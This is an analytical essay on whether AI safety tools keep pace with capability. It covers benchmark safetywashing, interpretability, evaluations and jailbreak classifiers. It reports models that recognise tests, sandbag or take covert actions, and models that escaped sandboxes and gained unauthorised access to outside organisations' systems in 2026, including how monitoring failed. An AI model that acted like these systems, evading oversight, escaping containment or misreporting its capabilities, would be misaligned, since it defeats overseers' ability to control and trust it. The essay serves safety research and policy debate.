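Some forecasts cannot be tested yet because their dates haven't arrived, and forecasts of rare disasters may remain untestable long after that. If the yearly chance of a major human-caused epidemic is 1.5%, there is an 86% chance that ten years will pass without one. If the yearly chance is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance. A decade without an epidemic would therefore do little to show which estimate was right, even though one risk is five times the other.

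## Measuring whether safety tools are keeping pace

Judging whether safety tools are keeping pace with AI requires a way to compare protection with capability. Researchers have rough measures of capability, such as METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, but they don't agree on any measure of protection. Several popular safety scores mostly measure how capable a model is.

### A gap without units

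Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the comparison as a subtraction:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

$C_{\text{AI}}$ is the capability of AI systems, at time *t*, to do things that have serious consequences. $C_{\text{control}}$ is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor, limit and interrupt what the AI does. The "capability-control gap", *G*, widens whenever capability grows faster than control.

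They treat the formula as shorthand, because neither term has an agreed measure. Suppose, for example, that a model's time horizon grows from 4 hours to 12, while the time an expert needs to get past its filters grows from 10 minutes to 5 hours. If we subtract, the gap widens from 3 hours 50 minutes to 7 hours. If we divide, it narrows, because capability goes from 24 times protection to 2.4 times. Both quantities are in hours, but an hour spent breaking filters doesn't cancel out an hour of task length, so neither calculation shows whether anyone is safer. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 wouldn't help either.

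Even with a shared unit, the direction of the gap would not show whether a system is safe, because the gap may be widening but still leave a comfortable margin, or shrinking but already be unsafe. A single total also hides weak points. For example, excellent filters on biology questions do not restrict an agent that has more network access than it needs. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore recommend assessing each kind of failure separately, for a system as people actually use it.

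They also compare the time between important changes to a system with the time needed to assess and respond to each change. If changes come every two months and assessment and response take four, some changes will go into use before anyone has checked them, unless existing restrictions cover them or the developer waits. This comparison is at least measurable, since both intervals are in months.

### The Safetywashing study

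The obvious stand-in for control is a model's score on safety benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether these scores measure anything separate from capability:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of those scores that best separates the models. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they called each model's value on it a "capabilities score".
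3. They scored the same models on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer.
4. For each benchmark they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. This compares rankings, so it is 100% if both put the models in the same order, and −100% if one reverses the other.

For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A "safety" benchmark that correlates at least that strongly with capability is hard to tell apart from another ability test. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

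| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising what is ethical (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Not repeating common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Answers that a judge prefers (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Confidence that matches accuracy (RMS calibration error) | 20.1% |
| Refusing harmful requests despite human-written jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
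| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied closely track a model's capability. A company could raise its scores on these benchmarks by training a larger model, then advertise the result as progress on safety. They call this "safetywashing".

Calibration shows how it can happen by accident. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, has two parts (lower is better):

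$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p - c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[p(1 - p)\right]$$

Here *c* is the model's stated confidence and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence. A model that is right 60% of the time and always claims 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always claims 90%. The first part is zero for both, but the second part is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger one, which makes the stronger model look much better calibrated. When Ren and colleagues compared models by Brier score, the correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. With a measure that keeps only the first part, it fell to 20.1%.

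The sign of the correlation between a safety problem and model capability is as useful as its size for judging pace. A problem that shrinks as models become more capable may go away without special effort, but if it grows with capability, as sycophancy and dangerous knowledge did in these models, safety work has to improve just to keep the risk where it is.

These correlations describe models from 2024 and earlier, which differed in safety training as well as in capability. If the companies with the strongest models later trained hardest against jailbreaks, the correlation between capability and jailbreak resistance could turn positive even though capability itself didn't improve resistance. A property that correlates highly with capability can still matter for safety, since a model that gives the right dose of a drug is safer to ask than one that gives the wrong dose.

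Ren and colleagues also call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for safety research, because intuitive arguments poorly predict which benchmarks will track capability. This seems too strong. Many alignment theorists worry about systems that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, and the benchmarks in the study were not built to detect this.

### What later studies found

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked a similar question about AI agents. They ran up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found that the answer depends on the scoring method.

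The clearest example is R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of agents' actions are safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all 21 could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

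F1 correlated strongly with scores on a general knowledge test (0.76), but the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared hardly did (0.16). A developer could therefore use the same benchmark to argue either that safety follows from capability or that it doesn't.

The benchmarks also ranked models differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model, got the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks. On R-Judge, it judged only 4% of the harmless records to be safe. The AgentHarm score depends on how much of each harmful task the agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. This effect, the reverse of safetywashing, may partly explain why a weak model did so well.

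Small samples can mislead researchers here too. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between the two benchmarks when they compared seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a deeper difficulty in measuring protection. The measure has to combine how often a safeguard fails with how much damage the model could do when it fails, and the potential damage keeps changing. GPT-5 is better than GPT-2 on any test of knowledge, but one could reasonably judge it less safe, because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon. A model that refuses 99% of dangerous requests may still cause more harm than one that complies with all of them incompetently.

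*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on how agents fail, found that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability by substantially more than one would expect from gains in general capability. If that holds, developers can deliberately improve safety, at least in part.

### Counting people and money

Because it is hard to measure how much protection safety tools provide, people often count researchers instead. In 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, roughly 600 of them on technical problems. His estimate for 2022 was about 400 in total.

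This growth, less than threefold in three years, has no common unit with the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute either, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show that safety is hopelessly behind. One team that builds a good filter can protect every user of a model, while a hundred researchers may spend years on a method that never works. Formal models of safety research therefore separate the amount of research from its productivity, meaning how much a given amount lowers the risk.

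Headcounts also depend on who counts as a safety researcher. If about half of the safety benchmarks track general capability, some people who work to improve scores on them are doing capability research labeled as safety research. Headcounts also exclude the safety work that AI systems now do.

Spending has the same weaknesses as a measure, and a promised budget can overstate even the effort made. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share.

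The alternative is to take one tool at a time and compare what its developers said it would do with what it does now.

### Interpretability

Interpretability has an unusually clear target date. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

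In the same essay, Amodei warned that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his dates, the full tool might come three to nine years after the systems that need it. He called this a race, but one in which partial progress counts because each advance lets researchers diagnose more problems.

Amodei's evidence was mostly about what researchers could see inside models. They had found over 30 million "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. A feature is a combination of neurons that corresponds to a concept people can recognise. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, which would mean they had found about 3% at most. But this percentage is a poor measure of safety, because researchers could find 90% of the features and still miss the one that matters for deception.

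A more useful test is whether the tools help people find a fault in a model. Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. This was progress, but the teams knew there was something to find, which an inspector of a new model wouldn't know.

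A less encouraging result came in March 2025, when the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders, the method used to find those millions of features, were worse than linear probes, a much simpler technique, at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. A linear probe checks for one chosen pattern in the model's internal activity. Probes are useful when people know what they want to detect, but Amodei's target requires finding problems that nobody has thought to look for.

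By November 2026, Anthropic was assessing a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, using interpretability, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testers, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A careful developer would use several methods even if interpretability worked well. But Anthropic also worries that the model's suspicion of tests makes its real behaviour harder to predict, and it would have less reason to worry if interpretability could already detect most problems reliably.

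### Evaluations

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) warned that many existing evaluations were limited indicators of capability or safety. The company's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) cautioned that a claim that one model is safer than another is only as sound as the tests it is based on.

The 2026 paper identifies several gaps, including the use of refusal rates to measure safety. As Business Standard explains, a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test of refusals but fail a person in crisis who needed sympathy and directions to human help. Anthropic wants developers to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

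Safety tests that ask only single questions can also miss users who begin with harmless requests and gradually reveal a harmful purpose. In one of Anthropic's examples, someone planning a romance scam claims to be helping a widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Anthropic therefore recommends simulating whole conversations, with a second AI model playing the user, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

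The number of turns in a test can greatly change a model's pass rate. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a harmful answer at each turn, and the turns are independent. It would pass 98% of single-question tests, but the same model would get through a 20-turn conversation without a harmful answer only 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or 67%, of the time.

The scoring can also be unreliable. Ryan notes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that results may depend on the order of the answer options, or on whether the questions are multiple-choice or open. Developers often use AI models to grade the answers, and a grader may pass a response because it includes a warning, even if harmful information follows. Anthropic recommends checking these graders against human experts and reporting the statistical uncertainty, so that readers can tell a real improvement from noise.

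Critics have also questioned what companies infer from their results. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a LessWrong post, argues that developers report strong results on dangerous capabilities and then declare the model safe, usually without explaining why the results support that conclusion. In a test of biological risk, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce work done with the help of Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. Anthropic judged that this did not cross its next threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what number would have crossed it. Without such a number, nobody can tell how long is left to prepare the next safeguard.

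### Models that recognise tests

Better questions don't help much if a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A model might also "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, for instance on a test of dangerous abilities.

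Models' awareness of being tested makes it harder to know whether safety training has worked. In 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that its user would want. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. So the training probably helped, but by less than the thirtyfold drop suggests.

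Anthropic's recent models raise the same question on a larger scale. The company put them in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a restricted computing environment. Most of the tasks could only be solved by going outside it. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used files or credentials placed outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
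| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is one of the clearest safety gains any developer has reported in 2026. But Mythos 5.2 and the version of it that Anthropic sells more widely expressed suspicion that they were being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model.

Suppose Mythos 5.2 always stays inside the sandbox when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in half of the scenarios, it would have left the sandbox in 6.2% of the others, which is still far below Mythos 5's 39%. Test awareness could therefore hide a good part of the remaining risk. To explain the whole improvement, though, Mythos 5.2 would have to suspect a test in 92% of the scenarios.

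Similar doubts apply to Anthropic's broader alignment assessments. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, agreed that Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview would probably have detected a model with consistent hidden aims. But the researcher based this view largely on prior expectations and found the experimental evidence fairly weak. Anthropic had used tests of ability to argue that the model couldn't evade monitoring, and the model may have recognised those tests and deliberately underperformed.

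Researchers have made some progress on making tests realistic, which was part of the reason the OpenAI team built its tests from users' past conversations. UK AISI placed models in simulated work at an AI company to see whether they would sabotage research. The models couldn't reliably distinguish the simulation from actual use when AISI used real tasks, but they could sometimes recognise scenarios written specifically to test safety. AISI found no sabotage by three Anthropic models, the latest of them a preview of Opus 4.5, but adds that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

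Interpretability offers a rough check on how much a model's good behaviour depends on suspecting a test. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, researchers found internal patterns associated with the idea that a situation was a test. Suppressing these patterns made the model misbehave somewhat more often in some scenarios. The check is limited by how well researchers can find the relevant patterns. Anthropic also advises caution about tests that find bad behaviour. Its automated searches look for interesting failures, so the failure rate in them is not what to expect in real use, and a scenario matters less if nothing like it could plausibly arise there.

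### Safeguards against misuse

Safeguards against misuse have improved more measurably than any other tool, partly because testers can measure how hard it is to get past them.

In early 2025, Anthropic researchers reported on classifiers, separate AI programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. In a test, a version of Claude refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but required almost 24% more computing.

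UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a similar pattern across the industry. Its testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried, but for some systems this now took skilled people hours instead of minutes. Protection also varied widely between companies and between types of misuse. The extra time helps against impatient amateurs, but much less against a well-funded group, which may need to find only one method that works.

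Amodei explained in his interpretability essay why progress takes this form. Developers cannot list all possible jailbreaks, so they learn of one only when someone finds it. A safeguard that has resisted testers for a hundred hours may still fail in the next hour.

More recent work has made safeguards less disruptive. Anthropic sells the model behind Mythos 5.2 more widely as Fable 5.2, with stricter safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. If so, this is also progress, because companies and customers have less reason to switch off a filter that rarely interferes with legitimate work. But these gains last only while the developer keeps the model's weights private.

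### Containment and the 2026 incidents

In 2026 containment failed at two of the leading AI companies.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and gained access to the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. It later emerged that they had also breached a second company. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

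Investigators found that several precautions were missing or had not worked. In *We can't trust them completely*, a report for Fortune, Gioino (2026) writes that OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's monitoring also failed to flag what was happening, according to the company's own technical report. At Anthropic, the models in the three incidents ran without the safety monitoring and classifiers that the company uses on public versions.

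The companies have since tightened their procedures. Anthropic hardened its test environments, paused many evaluations that give models internet access, and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still need internet access. These changes are sensible, but they came after the failures. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox tests suggests that newer models are less inclined to leave a weak sandbox, but it doesn't make the sandbox any better at containing a model that does try to leave, which is its purpose.

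If containment fails, developers have to notice quickly. The UK AISI study *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch AI agents' misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Missing tools and unused tools

In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies had some of the relevant safeguards but had not switched them on. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, made this point to reporters in Washington at the end of September. Chan described models inside AI companies that hadn't necessarily been through much safety testing, and said that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that running with cyber safeguards off and doing too little red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a system's protections) had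 potentially contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he did not name one.

Failing to use a safeguard is a very different problem from not having one. Nobody yet has the "MRI for AI" that Amodei hopes for, or a safety test that advanced models reliably fail to recognise as a test, and more money and staff may not produce either in time. But a company that already runs classifiers on its public models could presumably run them on its internal models too, although this would take more computing power and be less convenient.

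Evaluators turn safeguards off in some tests to learn what a model can do without them, since an attacker may find a way around them or steal the weights. If filters blocked every dangerous request, the test wouldn't show what the model itself can do. Containment is more important during these tests because it may be the only protection left. A developer could switch off the model's refusals but leave on a separate monitor that stops the test if the model reaches anything outside its environment.

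Switching everything on would not have been enough by itself, because some of the tools that were used were inadequate. OpenAI had some monitoring in place, but it didn't raise the alarm. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

Unused safeguards also make published tests harder to interpret. Chan suggested that the evaluations companies release with a model may not represent how they have used it. A score obtained with every safeguard running is weak evidence about earlier months when the company used the model internally without them. If the system is dangerous, protection may matter most during those months, because only the developer can see what it is doing.

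Whether companies use the safeguards they already have is easier to measure than a gap between AI capabilities and the ability to control them. One could ask a company which of its existing safeguards were running on each internal system, and on what dates. The company's answers would be hard to check, however. As Chan put it, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models."

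## The argument that safety tools will arrive late

Many people who worry about general AI expect safety tools to arrive late even if developers want them. Max Tegmark, a physicist whose group at MIT studies AI safety, wrote in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that people are closer to building general AI than to knowing how to align or control it. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. Six months later, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind published something close to one, though they call it exploratory and defer the question of superintelligence.

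The argument for lateness has four premises:

1. Some safety work needs systems that do not yet exist.
2. Some of it needs serial time, meaning research time that extra researchers cannot shorten, because each step needs the result of the one before.
3. Competition and money favour work on capability over work on safety.
4. Once a system is capable enough, people may be unable to correct a failure.

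Suppose work on a tool can begin only when AI reaches a certain level, and the tool then takes *d* years to build. AI becomes able to do the harm *g* years after the work begins. The tool is late if *d* is greater than *g*. Steps that must be done in order keep *d* long however many people join in, and competition shortens *g*. If *d* is five years and *g* is three, the tool is two years late. If a race doubles the pace of AI progress, *g* shrinks to 18 months and the tool is three and a half years late. How much the delay matters depends on the last premise, because people can tolerate a late tool if they can repair the damage in the meantime.

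### Work that needs systems nobody has built

Results from weak systems may not hold for strong ones. For example, researchers could not study how language models behave when they detect signs of a test until some models could detect them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that people also use this premise to argue for developing AI quickly, because if alignment research advances mainly when AI does, slowing AI down would slow alignment research too.

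In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2014) gave a more general reason to think that early work is often wasted. He argued that people are "nearsighted with respect to time", so they can't see what form a distant danger will take or how best to tackle it. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learn that a different part of AI mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

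Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. A field heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course sooner. People who train early have longer to use their skills. Recruitment compounds, and Ord thought that an hour spent on it could produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, training and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks for later decades. He made an exception for early research that helps people judge whether a risk is credible or earns the field academic respect.

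Ord's schedule relied on surveys in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, only 13 years remained, and someone who followed his advice would have spent ten of them mostly on preparation. But he was right about nearsightedness, since few people in 2014 expected that the leading systems would be trained to predict text. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord starts from the view that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date, and asks what mix of work makes sense as a result.

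The main objection to this premise is that developers don't have to wait to build many of the tools. Shah and colleagues want them to strengthen sandboxes before any model can copy its own weights out of one, and to improve misuse detection as models get better at hacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that some protections are political, such as an agreement between the US and China that removes the loser's reason to start a war. Negotiators can start on such an agreement now, since progress in machine learning won't produce one.

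That reply works well for containment, security and law, where people mostly need to know what a system might do. It works less well for alignment, where they need to know what goals a particular system has. Tegmark complains that most alignment work trains language models not to *say* bad things, rather than not to *want* them. Researchers can practise the harder task of changing what models want on present models, but they won't learn whether their methods work on stronger models until they have them.

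### Serial time

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a toy example to argue that serial time matters in alignment research. Suppose alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different researchers work on in parallel. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take one researcher 25 years. Forty researchers would finish in 25 years, with four on the long problems and 36 on the rest. Forty thousand would take just as long. If general AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years is fatal, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of divisible work.

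Soares argues that in deep conceptual work, researchers often build a field around slightly wrong ideas, and the next generation learns enough from them to find better ones. If alignment needs three such generational changes, a five-year crash programme will fail however many people join it. He says work that depends on observing current models is easier to divide among researchers.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research. The slow part might be defining what developers want a system to pursue, precisely enough that the definition still holds under extreme optimisation and when the system's understanding of the world changes. People have disagreed about some of the concepts involved for thousands of years.

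Nobody has measured how much serial time alignment needs, and informed people disagree widely. Ord felt least sure about serial depth, because the examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most. The LessWrong post puts the chance that aligning superintelligence is really hard at 60% or more, and argues that even a 15% chance of needing a pause of ten years or longer would make Anthropic's strategy look reckless. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, agreed that 15% would matter but put the chance at about 5%, and later at 2% to 5%.

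Hatfield-Dodds added that he might put a much higher number on a different claim, that alignment will take years of serial research *with models stronger than today's*. A planner should be more worried than his low number alone would justify, because that research can't begin until the stronger models exist, and the years spent waiting for them don't count toward it.

His colleague Drake Thomas doubts that people have to solve the whole problem at once. He asks whether an AI with an IQ of 150 could help align one with an IQ of 155, in a way people can check, and so on upwards. This would replace a few very long problems with many short ones. But the short ones would still come one after another, and twenty steps of three months each would take five years.

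In a reply to Soares's post *A note about differential technological development*, a reader suggested measuring a different interval, from when people understand the basic shape of the systems that will lead to general AI until strong superintelligence arrives. The reader guessed that each doubling of this interval might be worth 0.5% to 1% of the value of the future. That is a large gain, but far less than what is at stake in Soares's example, where two years determine the whole outcome.

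There is at least one real case to compare with these guesses. Training models on human judgements of their behaviour, still a standard alignment method, took five years to go from an influential demonstration in 2017 to a mass-market product, ChatGPT, in 2022. That is longer than Ord's business examples and much shorter than 25 years. But few researchers expect this method to be enough for superintelligence, so its history provides little evidence about how long a sufficient one would take.

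### Competition and money

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition reduces safety. *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

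A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it. The cut also costs it *ε*/*n*, because its AI is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

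$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n} \quad \Rightarrow \quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the result is more than 1, they choose total safety. With two bitter rivals and *µ* = 1, safety settles at 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five rivals, the chance of disaster is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. These give the following chances of disaster:

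| Situation | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when *µ* is higher, meaning that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. Surprisingly, more information makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that can see a rival close behind. AI companies publish test scores for most of their new models, so their situation is closest to the right-hand column.

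In this model, precautions only slow a team down. A reader in the forum thread *AI arms race* objected that teams need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making a commercial version of this point, that if one badly designed household robot cooked the family's cat for dinner, the whole domestic robot industry would be out of business. Tegmark also expects great profits for any company that works out how to control general AI.

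The commercial incentive exists mostly for failures that customers can see. A bank will pay more for an agent that doesn't lose its files, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against an agent that behaves well for years and then misbehaves, or against harm that falls mainly on other people. The model is also weak because it assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything. Real companies release AI models every few months and swap the lead, so they have less reason to stake everything on one release. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training after its agents got out of their test environments, whereas the teams in the model would never pause.

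On the other side is Jan Leike, who helped lead the OpenAI team that reportedly never got the computing power the company had promised it. When he resigned in May 2024, he said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that speed alone reduces safety work, even if nobody deliberately cuts corners. Suppose that racing makes AI development twice as fast. Researchers then have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. If a thousand people work on safety and a generation used to last a year, they now put in 500 person-years per generation instead of 1,000. The same is true of every later generation, so by the time AI reaches any given level of capability, people have done less safety work than they would have without the race.

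This assumes that all else is equal, but a race may also bring in money and staff. If the number of safety researchers doubled too, they would still put in 1,000 person-years per generation. But extra staff would not speed up serial work, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect fierce competition to draw both people and AI systems towards capability work. The exact halving also depends on all safety work taking calendar time. If researchers can learn some things as soon as they have a new model, the loss is smaller, but some loss remains as long as any of the work takes time.

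Racing also makes existing tools less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who compares the highest level of capability a developer can handle safely with the level it has reached. Evaluations can show that a developer is about to exceed the safe level. The developer then has to hold back, and one under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little from the warning.

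Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the incentives with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. People who favour racing would give each side 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the added risk of catastrophe. Even with this change, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. They are unsure what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, and they rest their case on the claim that countries can influence whether rivals race.

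In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warned again that a contest between the US and China could become a race to the bottom on safety. They also judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the rivalry between American companies is currently better evidence that competition makes safety tools arrive late.

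### Whether people get a second try

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers must get alignment right the first time they build an AI system strong enough to kill everyone. Developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose a system's aims precisely. They can test their alignment methods only on weaker systems, and if the methods then fail on the first system that is strong enough, nobody will be left to fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but usually can't reach once it has left.

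Yudkowsky and Soares don't believe that alignment is unsolvable. Yudkowsky said, in a remark that Yampolskiy quotes, that he would feel "very relaxed" about people eventually solving it if they had 200 years and no penalty for failing. He and Soares think that people have neither enough time nor the chance to fail and try again, so they want governments to stop the development of superintelligence.

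Google DeepMind's plan relies on the opposite expectation, that capabilities will grow smoothly enough for people to learn from weaker systems as they go. Shah and colleagues can accept some surprises, as long as no model goes from hopeless to reliable at a task in a single step. The surprises must also be rare enough to deal with using reasonable effort, and must affect a narrow skill rather than everything at once.

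Their evidence is decent but not overwhelming. A historical search by Katja Grace and colleagues found several technologies that made more than a century's usual progress in one jump, but such cases were rare. In AI, one study predicted average scores on broad tests after a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points, a wide margin when deciding how soon a safeguard must be ready. Scores on single skills sometimes jump, though almost never from the level of random guessing to over 90% in one increase of scale.

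Smooth growth may still leave developers little time to learn. Shah and colleagues measure smoothness against inputs rather than time, and they accept that AI systems that do research could make those inputs grow extremely fast. Ten small steps in ten weeks would give developers ten chances to practise but hardly any time to study the results. They propose giving more of the safety work to AI as well.

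Smooth growth in capability can also cause a sudden rise in danger. If a takeover requires many steps to all succeed, steady gains on each step can quickly turn a negligible chance of success into a serious one, just as scores can leap on a test that gives no partial credit. A system may also behave well only because a takeover attempt would fail, in which case its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger system would behave.

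The incidents of 2026 give some support to DeepMind's view. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still far too weak to take over, people found out, and the companies changed their procedures. If dangerous behaviour usually appears while systems are this weak, people will get warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a repair that works on a weak system may fail on a strong one, and the incidents don't rule this out. A more capable system might also avoid such behaviour until it was confident of winning. Still, the incidents are some evidence against the view that there will be no serious warnings before the final failure.

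Leike has criticized OpenAI's priorities, but he has been among the more optimistic alignment researchers. In a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he set the goal of aligning an AI that could make faster progress on alignment than people can, which is more modest than solving alignment for every future system. He thought people could check the AI's work because judging research is generally easier than producing it, and that they could improve their methods by testing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust with the job. The two sides disagree about whether an AI can be very useful for alignment research while people can still catch its mistakes and lies.

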